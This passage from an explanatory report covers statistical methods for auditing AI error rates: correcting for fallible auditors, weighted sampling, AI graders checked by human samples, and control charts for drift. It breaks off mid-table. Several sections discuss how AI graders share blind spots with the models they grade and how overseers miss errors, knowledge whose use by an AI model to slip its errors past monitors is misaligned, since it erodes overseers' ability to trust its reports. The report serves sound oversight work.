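The method saves the most work when the inspector checks outputs one at a time and stops as soon as the result is clear enough. Klie and colleagues calculate that this can cut the number of checks by up to half compared with estimating the error rate. They tried it on 24,799 labelled film-review texts, 2.01% of which were mislabelled. A plan designed to accept batches with a 2% error rate and reject those with 5% needed about 155 checks on average. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would have taken between 260 and 501 checks, depending on the rate they assumed in advance. A stricter plan, with limits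 of 1% and 3%, needed about 462 checks and gave inconsistent results because the true rate lay between the two limits.

These savings make sense for a company deciding whether to send back a batch of labels, but less so for a supervisor who needs an accurate belief about an AI's error rate. Under the insurer's rule, three errors and 30 errors both produce a "fail", although they suggest rates of 1% and 10%. If the cost of a check rises from $10 to $30, the break-even rate becomes 3%. A "fail" against the old limit doesn't show whether the AI's error rate is above the new one, but the supervisor can still compare "six errors in 300" with it. The supervisor also can't combine several months of verdicts the way the insurer combined the counts from six audits into 23 errors in 1,200 claims.

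Stopping early also distorts the sample's error rate, since inspectors tend to stop just after a run of errors or a run of clean outputs. Klie and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to inspect at least a full first sample, which gives a rough estimate of the rate.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the interval includes the pass mark. In its example, an agent needs a pass rate of 85%, but after 50 trials the interval extends down to 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The insurer's six errors in 300 would be inconclusive too, since the interval includes 1%. A third verdict reflects the uncertainty better than a forced pass or fail, but giving the supervisor the interval would be simpler.

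### What counts as an error

These calculations treat each audited output as clearly right or wrong, but somebody has to decide which. CMS (2026) counts a Medicare payment as improper if it is too high or too low, or if there is too little information to tell whether it was proper. The agency stresses that the resulting rate of 6.55% does not measure fraud. The rate is a share of the money paid, equal to $28.83 billion, whereas the insurer's 2% is a share of decisions. If an AI's errors fall mostly on large claims, its error rate will be higher by value than by number.

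Suppose the insurer's auditor checks 300 decisions and finds six that are wrong and nine that are correct but missing a form. The error rate is 2% if only wrong decisions count as errors and 5% if missing forms count too. Either figure can be useful, but a supervisor who thinks 5% is the share of wrong decisions will expect two and a half times as many as there are. The insurer should write down what counts as an error before anyone sees the sample, and should report the two kinds of fault separately. The rule should also say which information counts, because a refusal that was right on the file may turn out to be mistaken if a witness comes forward a week later.

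A written rule doesn't prevent all disputes. When a Medicare contractor disagrees with a finding, the auditors review the claim again, and the contractor can then appeal to a CMS panel, which applies the rules in force at the time of treatment. Each contractor may dispute only two claims a month. Unlimited disputes could push the measured error rate down, because people usually contest findings that they made a mistake and rarely complain that the auditor missed one. To offset this, the insurer could have a second adjuster recheck a random sample of the claims the first marked correct.

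### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors make mistakes of two kinds. An auditor's sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that they mark as wrong, and their specificity is the share of correct decisions that they mark as correct. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. If the true error rate is *p*, the sensitivity is *s* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the auditor will on average find an error rate of

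*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the real errors the auditor finds, and the second is the correct decisions they wrongly flag. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it.

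Suppose the insurer's auditor catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 claims, they would flag 180 of the 200 real errors and 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions. The measured error rate would be 2.78% instead of the true 2%, and more than a third of the flagged decisions would be correct. The correction recovers the true rate: (2.78% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 2%.

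A 1% false-alarm rate is a serious problem here because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If the AI erred on 20% of claims, the same auditor would report 18.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the AI improved until it erred on only 0.3%, the auditor would report 1.27%, and the insurer would go on checking every claim at a loss. However good the AI becomes, the rate this auditor reports will on average be no lower than the break-even of 1%.

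The correction makes an estimate less biased but often less precise. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be near zero or several times the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which earlier researchers had estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The insurer would also have trouble estimating its auditor's specificity. An auditor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 13% chance of raising no false alarms on 200 claims known to be correct, which would make its specificity look perfect.

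The formula can also give a negative error rate, which is impossible. If the auditor flags two claims in 300 and the insurer assumes a 1% false-alarm rate, the corrected error rate is about −0.4%. This may be chance, or the assumed false-alarm rate may be too high. If the auditor flags correct and wrong decisions equally often, *s* − *f* is zero and the audit contains no information about the error rate. This is true of an auditor who approves everything, even though that auditor is right about 98% of the insurer's claims. Error rates measured by AI graders need the same correction.

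### Double review

Reducing auditors' mistakes is usually better than correcting for them afterwards. Suppose a second adjuster, as accurate as the first, reworks the same claims without seeing the first one's answers, and their mistakes are independent. The result depends heavily on what the insurer does when the two adjusters disagree.

| When a claim counts as wrong | Real errors counted | Correct decisions wrongly counted | Rate found when the true rate is 2% |
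|---|---|---|---|
| One adjuster flags it | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Either of two flags it | 99% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Both of two flag it | 81% | 0.01% | 1.6% |
| Two agree, with a third settling disagreements | 97% | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Adding a second adjuster makes the estimate worse if the insurer counts as an error every claim that either adjuster flags. Sending disagreements to a third adjuster nearly removes the bias, and only about seven of the 300 claims would need a third review. Most of the added expense comes from having the second adjuster review all 300.

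These figures hold only if the adjusters' mistakes are independent, and adjusters who learned from the same manual may make some of the same ones. Klie and colleagues point out that widely used datasets contain a noticeable share of wrong labels even where annotators largely agreed.

### Work with no agreed right answer

For some work, there may be no more reliable expert to ask. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that carry out research into making AI safe. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, as in checking a mathematical proof, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that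 an AI is safe to release.

Reviewers will probably find errors in AI-produced research especially hard to catch. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. And its mistakes may be related, because copies of one model share the same training. If ten AI-written papers support the same conclusion but rest on one false assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

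This argument is mostly about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and that science has often corrected its own mistakes, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". But they argue that AI safety research can't safely rely on learning from its mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anyone catches the error.

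Random sampling removes bias in which outputs the auditor sees, but not in how the auditor judges them. Suppose auditors find serious flaws in 5% of an AI's research reports and never raise a false alarm. The true rate is 5.6% if they catch 90% of the flawed reports, but 25% if they catch only 20%. Auditing ten times as many reports would make the 5% figure more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap between 5.6% and 25%. Without ground truth, nobody can measure what share of the flawed reports the auditors catch.

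Double review helps catch careless mistakes and shows where experts disagree, but it doesn't help with errors that all reviewers tend to miss. Comprehension audits have a related weakness, since a team can fully understand a piece of research and still be wrong about what it shows.

Later events can sometimes show whether an output was correct. For example, another laboratory may repeat an experiment, or a court may rule on a refused claim. Organisations should choose a random sample of outputs before the outcomes are known and follow up every one. If they only wait for reports of errors, they will count flawed work that nobody revisits as correct.

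Reviewers can also practise on easier tasks with known answers. For experiments on oversight, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using work that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, and research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended. An organisation could give non-specialist reviewers a mixture of sound and flawed work, with specialists' verdicts as the ground truth, and use the results to estimate sensitivity and false-alarm rates. Edwards and colleagues accept such estimates only if they carry over to the population under study. Reviewers who catch 70% of the flaws in finished, well-understood research may catch far fewer in research that nobody yet knows how to judge, so the 70% is best treated as optimistic.

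## Audits that check likely errors more often

At a 2% error rate, a random audit of 300 claims finds about six errors, so the auditor spends 98% of the time reworking correct decisions. Checking only suspicious claims finds more errors, but the supervisor learns nothing about the rest. With a long-established method from survey statistics, the auditor can check suspicious claims more often and still estimate the overall error rate. Every claim must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the auditor must weight each result by one divided by that chance.

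### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose the insurer's AI reports a confidence level with each decision. It has low confidence in 1,000 of the month's claims and gets 110 of them (11%) wrong. It gets 90 of the other 9,000 (1%) wrong, for the usual total of 200 errors, or 2% of all claims. An auditor who checks only low-confidence claims would report an error rate of about 11%, more than five times the true rate.

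Now suppose the auditor draws 150 claims at random from each group. Each low-confidence claim has a 15% chance of selection, so each one in the sample stands for 6.67 claims. Each of the others has a chance of 1 in 60 and stands for 60. On average, the auditor finds 16.5 errors in the first group and 1.5 in the second. Dividing 18 errors by 300 checks gives 6%, which is still far too high. The weighted count is

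16.5 × 6.67 + 1.5 × 60 = 110 + 90 = 200 errors,

or 2% of 10,000 claims. In general,

estimated error rate = (sum of 1/chance of selection, over the errors found) ÷ (number of claims).

This works because a wrong decision with a 1-in-60 chance of being selected is left out of 59 audits out of 60 and counts as 60 errors in the other one. On average it counts once, like every other error.

The insurer has to set and record each claim's chance of selection before drawing the sample. If a reviewer picks claims by instinct, those chances are unknown, so nobody can weight the results. Very small chances are also a problem, because a single error found in a claim with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection adds 1,000 errors to the month's estimate.

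The AI's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the auditor uses it only to sort claims into groups. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on questions with images, and all of them were overconfident, one by nearly 60 percentage points. An overconfident model can still tend to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

### How to divide the checks

With a fixed number of checks, the most precise estimate comes from a rule called Neyman allocation. It gives each group a share of the checks in proportion to

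size of group × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the group's error rate. Large groups need more checks, and so do groups whose error rates are closer to 50%, because their results vary more by chance. For the insurer, the two products are 1,000 × 0.313 = 313 and 9,000 × 0.0995 = 895. Out of 300 checks, about 78 should go to low-confidence claims and 222 to the others.

The 78–222 split modestly lowers the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, from 0.81 percentage points for a plain random audit of 300 claims to 0.70 points. A plain audit would need about 400 claims to be as precise, so the split saves the insurer about 100 careful reworks a month, or roughly $5,000 at $50 each.

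Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 90 errors among the 9,000 confident decisions. Even if the insurer knew the low-confidence group's exact error rate and used all 300 checks on the confident decisions, the standard error would still be 0.52 points.

The gain is much larger when the confidence score separates right from wrong decisions well. If the low-confidence group contained 190 of the 200 errors, Neyman allocation would reduce the standard error to 0.40 points, and a plain audit would need about 1,200 claims to match that. The gain is also larger when the goal is to measure the error rate within the low-confidence group, since 78 checks measure it more precisely than the 30 or so that a plain audit would include.

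Dividing an audit's checks badly among groups of answers can give a less accurate estimate than checking a plain random sample. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 8,000 multiple-choice answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which got 80.5% of them right. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and repeated each kind of audit 5,000 times. With 200 checks, dividing them equally among the bands gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy, while dividing them in proportion to the size of each band gave 2.46 points. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal division did worse because most of the answers were in a few large bands, and it put too many checks in the small ones.

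Neyman allocation, calculated from the true accuracy of each band, gave 2.41 points, hardly better than proportional division. It also requires error rates that nobody knows before the audit. Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot, in which the auditor first checks ten outputs from each group and uses the results to divide the remaining checks. Ten is too few for the insurer, because ten confident decisions would contain no errors 90% of the time, and ten low-confidence ones would contain none 31% of the time. The insurer would do better to use error rates from earlier audits, or to divide the checks in proportion to group size, which is at worst about as precise as a plain random audit.

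### Adding an AI grader

An AI grader, a second AI that labels outputs as right or wrong, can examine all 10,000 claims cheaply. Its labels contain mistakes, but the insurer can measure those mistakes on a random sample that people also check. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientists who have many machine predictions and few trustworthy measurements. For an error rate, their formula is

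estimate = *G* − (*g* − *h*),

where *G* is the share of all claims that the grader flags as wrong, *g* is the share it flags in the human-checked sample, and *h* is the share that people find wrong in that sample. The part in brackets measures how far the grader overstates the error rate, and the formula subtracts it. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, survey statisticians already knew this as the difference estimator.

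Suppose the grader catches 70% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones. It flags 434 of the 10,000 claims, or 4.34%, more than double the true error rate. People then rework 300 random claims and find six errors, while the grader flags 13 of the same 300. In this sample, the grader's flags overstate the rate by seven claims in 300, or 2.33 points, so the corrected estimate is 4.34% − 2.33% = 2.01%.

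The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, because a random sample contains, on average, the same mix of the grader's mistakes as the full set of claims. A grader that flagged every claim would put the error rate at 100%. In the sample, it would flag all 300 claims when only six (2%) were wrong, overstating the error rate by 98 percentage points. Subtracting 98 points from 100% would give a corrected estimate of 2%. The insurer has to keep the sample's answers away from anyone training or adjusting the grader. Otherwise, the grader could do better on the sample than on the other claims, and the correction would be too small.

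An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With the grader that catches 70% of errors, the standard error is 1.08 points, which is worse than the 0.81 points from the same 300 human checks without any grader. Most of the grader's flags are false alarms, and the number of false alarms in the sample varies by chance. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and fixes it by adjusting how much the grader counts:

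estimate = *h* + λ(*G* − *g*).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. For this grader, a λ of about 0.3 reduces the standard error to 0.72 points. A much better grader, which catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags only 0.2% of correct decisions, would reduce it to 0.36 points with λ at 1.

According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that choosing λ from the same sample can add substantial uncertainty when there are few human labels. The insurer's sample contains only six errors, so it should set λ using data from earlier months.

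The insurer can also have people check more of the kinds of claims on which the grader is less useful. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI rate every output and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output on which the AI's ratings are poor predictors of human ratings. As in Neyman allocation, more checks go where the outcome is hardest to predict, because people learn most there.

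### Why an old correction may not fit

The correction for a fallible auditor, which uses the auditor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, also works for a grader. In practice, it often saves no human work, even though the insurer could measure the two rates once and use them every month.

Choi and colleagues compared this method with plain random auditing for 56 pairings of a model with a grader. Even under ideal conditions, the grader reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings, and in none on the questions with images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a grader that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. Using Sonnet 5 would have taken four times as many human labels as having people check the answers directly. The comparison leaves out the work of finding wrong answers on which to test the grader. At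 a 2% error rate, someone would have to rework about 5,000 random claims to find 100 wrong ones.

The two rates can also change when the work changes. Some graders read the full record of an AI agent's run and decide whether it succeeded. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which one such grader recognised 84% of successful short runs but only 18% of successful long ones. If the insurer measured a grader like that on short claim files, the correction would fail as soon as the files got longer.

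Ameur and colleagues compared four agents in a partly simulated test. They based the correction on the grader's true average rates on one set of runs, then applied it to all four agents. The estimated success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Estimates that included a fresh random audit of each agent were biased by less than 0.3 percentage points.

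The audited estimate starts with a prediction for every run, based on a grader's verdict and features of the run. For each run that a person checks, it adds the difference between the person's verdict and the prediction, divided by that run's chance of selection. This weighting lets the auditor check suspicious runs more often and still correct the predictions. A minimum chance of selection keeps any single result from dominating the estimate.

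In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues tried to fix the old correction by measuring the grader separately on each of 48 kinds of run. Even with 4,800 labelled runs, the estimates were off by 7.7 points on average, because some kinds still had too few examples. Auditing a random 12% of the runs under study kept the average error at or below 2 points. The simulations assume that the human verdicts are right, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on real agents with live graders.

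### When the grader has the same blind spots

All of these methods include some human checks. Without those checks, an organisation would rely on the grader to notice the first AI's errors, and the two may misunderstand the same things.

Suppose 160 of the insurer's 200 errors come from a policy clause that the AI and the grader misread in the same way. The grader catches 36 of the other 40 errors and never raises a false alarm, so it reports an error rate of 0.36%. The supervisor, who already believed the rate was 0.3%, would take this as independent confirmation. If people reworked 300 random claims, they would find about six errors, of which the grader would have flagged about one and missed about five. The corrected estimate would be 0.36% + 5/300, or 2.0%.

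There is good evidence that AI graders make mistakes similar to those of the systems they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used AI models to grade other models' answers and compared the grades with the correct answers. Graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. They understated the accuracy of stronger models. People make the same mistake when they judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. The paper recommends checking each grader against correct answers separately for each model it grades.

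Progress in AI may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy.

Using several graders helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often graders made mistakes on the same examples when choosing the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten graders, made from five openly available models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between the errors of two graders was 0.21. By the formula for claims sampled in clumps,

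10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

so the panel gave about as much information about the average error rate as 3.5 independent graders.

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. By the same formula, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders, and using models from three different companies didn't help much. Combining leading models with weaker ones gave more independent information, although the three leading models still reached the right majority verdict more often on one of the two datasets.

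Changing the type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with "decision models", a cheaper, faster kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with instructions meant to prevent one likely cause. Some of those errors may reflect unwritten conventions or disagreements among the human raters rather than shared blind spots, but the study couldn't separate these explanations.

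Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among three graders, without human labels. This requires the graders' mistakes to be independent once the right answer is known. When Ameur and colleagues made simulated graders share more of their mistakes, the method's average error rose from 0.85 to 3.4 percentage points. An estimate that included human checks of a random 10% of runs stayed within 1 point on average.

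As with any audit, the corrected estimate still leaves out errors that the people checking the sample also miss.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Every day for over a year, the image-sharing platform Pinterest has combined weighted sampling, AI labels and human checks to estimate what share of its users' views go to content that breaks a given rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Counting user reports isn't enough, because many people who see harmful content don't report it, some because they were looking for it. The estimates were only weakly correlated with confirmed reports.

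Pinterest bases each item's chance of selection on the number of times people saw it, multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. An AI model labels the sample, and the company weights each result by one over the item's chance of selection. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the rule. The company doesn't publish the actual rates, so outsiders can't check how accurate they are.

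Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise, as Dobi and colleagues show in a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%. Multiplying the number of views by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Multiplying by the fourth power of the score made the interval almost three times as wide as multiplying by the score itself, because a few violations with low scores received very large weights. With a less informative risk score, the estimate stayed essentially unbiased but its interval widened by up to 63%, so an auditor can see the loss of precision.

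Errors in the AI labels are a more serious problem because weighting can't correct them. Even a low false-alarm rate inflates the count when violations are rare, as it did with the insurer's fallible auditor. Pinterest estimates how often the AI is wrong by sending human reviewers a random subsample chosen with the same kind of weighting. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but corrects it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

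That threshold is sensible but hard to verify for rare violations. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the threshold is one false alarm in 10,000. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless items without finding a false alarm to show that the rate is lower than that.

### Catching errors and counting them

Auditing can catch errors before they do harm, and it can measure how many there are. People often confuse these two aims. The table shows how well each aim is served by different ways of allocating 300 checks across the insurer's 1,000 low-confidence claims and 9,000 others.

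| Low-confidence claims checked | Other claims checked | Errors caught, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 6 | 0.79 points |
| 78 | 222 | 11 | 0.70 points |
| 150 | 150 | 18 | 0.77 points |
| 250 | 50 | 28 | 1.28 points |
| 300 | 0 | 33 | No valid estimate |

An equal split catches three times as many errors as the first row and also measures the overall error rate slightly more precisely. Beyond that, catching more errors makes the estimate less precise. The last row catches the most errors but provides no information about 90% of the claims.

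Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, present a method for the first aim. The user chooses what share of the AI's errors may escape auditing, say 20%, and the method tries to meet that limit with as few audits as possible. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

1. Audit every decision whose confidence is below a threshold.
2. Audit each of the other decisions with a small fixed probability, say 5%. These are spot checks.
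3. When a spot check finds an error above the threshold, raise the threshold a lot. When an audit finds an error below it, lower the threshold a little.

The upward steps are larger because each error found by a spot check represents 20 errors. With a 20% limit on escaped errors and a 5% spot-check rate, an upward step is 75 times the size of a downward one. The steps balance when 20% of errors escape.

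Gibbs and colleagues prove that, on average, the share of errors that escape differs from the chosen limit by no more than

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) ÷ (expected number of errors),

where *γ* is the spot-check probability and *η* controls the size of the steps. The proof needs no assumptions about the AI or its confidence scores, and it holds even if the AI changes. It does assume that the auditor is always right.

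The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If *η* is 0.01 and *γ* is 5%, the numerator is 120. The insurer's AI makes 200 errors a month, so the escaped share could be up to 60 percentage points from the limit after one month. After a year and 2,400 errors, it would be within 5 points. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and data labelling, the method roughly met its limits with fewer audits than random checking would need. But in the two safety tests, for example, errors were far more common than at the insurer, with 21% and 30% of the AI responses unsafe.

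A strict limit can also require many checks. The insurer would have to check all 1,000 low-confidence claims and about 5,000 of the others to let only 20% of all errors escape. Gibbs and colleagues offer an alternative that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions, which works better when errors are rare. The insurer could keep that share below 1% by checking fewer than 1,000 low-confidence claims.

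Neither limit gives the supervisor an error rate. If the AI's error rate rose from 2% to 10% and a fifth of the errors still escaped, the method would be working as intended, but escaped errors would have risen from 40 to 200 a month.

The spot checks can provide the missing estimate because each claim's chance of selection is known. Suppose the insurer checks all 1,000 low-confidence claims and 450 of the other 9,000 (a random 5%). It finds 110 errors in the first group and, on average, 4.5 in the second. Each error in the second group counts as 20 because only one in 20 of those claims was checked. The estimated total is therefore 110 + 90 = 200 errors, or 2% of all claims. The standard error is about 0.42 percentage points, smaller than for any split of 300 checks in the table.

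The spot checks are the only source of information about the confident decisions, which contain nearly half of the errors. At $50 each, they cost $22,500 a month and prevent about $4,500 of losses, so a manager who judged them by the errors they caught would probably cancel them. If $22,500 is too much, the insurer could spot-check 222 claims instead of 450 for about $11,000, which would raise the standard error to 0.60 points.

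Cancelling the spot checks would also break the method for catching errors. The threshold rises only when a spot check finds an error above it, so without spot checks it could only fall. Each error the auditors caught would reduce the number of claims they checked next, even if the AI was making many errors on the claims they no longer checked.

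## Noticing that the AI's error rate has changed

An audit estimates the error rate for the period its claims came from. Suppose the insurer has audited 300 random claims a month for a year and found errors in 72 of the 3,600. The supervisor rightly believes that the AI errs on 2% of claims. If the rate doubles in January, that belief becomes badly wrong, despite the year of good evidence behind it.

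Engineers call this kind of change drift, and it seems to be common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* cites an analysis of machine learning models on 32 datasets from four industries, in which 91% of the models got worse over time.

### What makes an error rate drift

The AI's error rate can change because its inputs change, even if the AI stays the same. The insurer's AI errs on 0.5% of windscreen claims and 8% of injury claims, so if injury claims grow from 20% to 40% of its work, its overall error rate rises from 2% to 3.5%. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) lists similar changes in hospitals, including a new scanner, a different way of taking images and a change in how common a disease is.

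The task may also change. If a new policy stops covering hire cars in January and the AI goes on paying for them, those payments are now errors, even though the files and the AI's answers look the same as before.

An AI's error rate can change when the supplier replaces the model or when a fault develops in the equipment or software around it. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. The cause was three infrastructure faults, one of which sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble first looked like normal variation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults right away and many user reports came first.

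Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints to three product changes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a caching change that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. Customers who used the models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A supervisor who watched only for new model releases could have missed all three.

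### Why a good record slows people down

A supervisor who predicts each audit's result from the average of all earlier audits will do well as long as the AI's error rate stays the same. After a change, the older audits keep the average close to the old rate. If the AI errs on 2% of claims for twelve months and then on 4% for three, the average over all fifteen months is only 2.4%.

Few people weight all their experience equally, but people are still slow to adjust. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After every decision, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser's next answer would be right. The adviser's accuracy changed without warning, in one experiment from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30%. The students'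 estimates moved slowly towards the new accuracy and never fully reached it.

Strickland and colleagues then compared several accounts of how the students were learning. The best overall was that people keep a slow-moving estimate but switch to a faster one when recent results differ sharply from it. Some students better fitted an account in which people start afresh whenever something seems to have changed. In the group whose adviser's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, 47% of the students who could be classified were best described as not learning at all. These students had feedback on every decision, whereas the insurer's supervisor learns the truth about 300 claims a month, most of them handled correctly.

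People also check a system less carefully when it has worked well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research suggesting that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Complacency could completely hide a rise in the AI's error rate. If the error rate doubles to 4% while the reviewer's catch rate halves to 7.5%, the reviewer will still find 30 errors a month.

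Supervisors can also be too quick to see a change. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, propose that people react mainly to the signals they observe and less to the system that produced them. A supervisor who does this would overreact to one bad result from a small, noisy audit when the AI's error rate rarely changes, and underreact to clear evidence of a change when the error rate changes often.

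### A failing AI and 48 medical participants

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with medical training notice when an AI fails. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They first read that the AI had scored 96% in validation. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

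The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake was a case of agreeing with the AI, which participants did 42% of the time. They were less accurate than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three blocks they were more accurate than the AI, but less accurate than people working without it.

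Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. This did not help them in the last block, where they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Even when asked, only a third of this group reported a decline in the AI's performance, though judging first should have made it easier to see. If participants were right about 80% of the time on their own, and their mistakes were independent of the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about a quarter of the first ten recordings and 80% of the last ten.

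One possible reason, based on the ratings, is that participants doubted themselves first when they and the AI disagreed. By the third block, people who judged first had become less sure of their own initial answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and suspect that the stated 96% accuracy encouraged this self-doubt. The procedure also never gave participants the true diagnosis, and the students whom Jones and colleagues tested without such feedback likewise kept following an assistant that was always wrong.

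The experiment is a poor guide to how quickly people would notice ordinary drift, because the AI's accuracy collapsed within 40 cases. That should be much easier to notice than a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. In the last block, the researchers also gave people a further clue by deliberately pairing each sound with a picture from a different recording. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the ratings, but it is unlikely to have caused the extra mistakes because unaided accuracy stayed steady.

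*CRiDiT*, the test system in which trust often stayed the same after the AI got worse, offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Its 15 participants used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a researcher secretly introduced flaws. When the system classified a participant as trusting the chatbot too much, it displayed a warning to verify the output. Measured trust didn't change on 21 of the 26 occasions when the warning was used alone. But the trust score depended mostly on whether participants accepted each response, and the researcher chose when to intervene, so the study can't show what caused trust to change or stay the same.

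### Setting an alarm in advance

The insurer can decide beforehand how many audit errors will count as a warning, so that it doesn't have to rely on anyone's impression. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts for this purpose. A control chart plots a figure over time with limits around its normal range, to separate ordinary variation from variation with a special cause.

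If the AI's error rate stays at 2%, a monthly audit of 300 claims finds six errors on average. If the insurer sounds an alarm at 11 or more errors, chance will produce a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the error rate rises to 4%, the audit has about a 66% chance of catching the change in the first month and an 88% chance of catching it within two months.

A false-alarm rate of 4% a month gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the limit to 13 errors would cut false alarms to about one every ten years. But a rise in the error rate to 3% would then go unnoticed for eight months on average, because each audit counts only that month's errors and a 3% rate rarely produces 13 in one month.

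### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from month to month. For the insurer it could work like this:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. Each month, add the number of errors the auditor found and subtract 8.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the score reaches 6.

The 8 subtracted each month lies between the six errors expected at a 2% error rate and the nine or twelve expected at 3% or 4%. The score therefore tends to fall while the AI's error rate stays at 2% and to climb once it has risen to 3% or 4%. Three months with ten errors each would take the score from 0 to 2, then 4, then 6, setting off the alarm even though no single month reached 11 errors.

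Without the floor at zero in the third step, a year of good audits would take the score far below zero, and the AI could then make many extra errors before the score climbed back to zero.

| Alarm rule | False alarms at a steady 2% | Average time to notice 3% | Average time to notice 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
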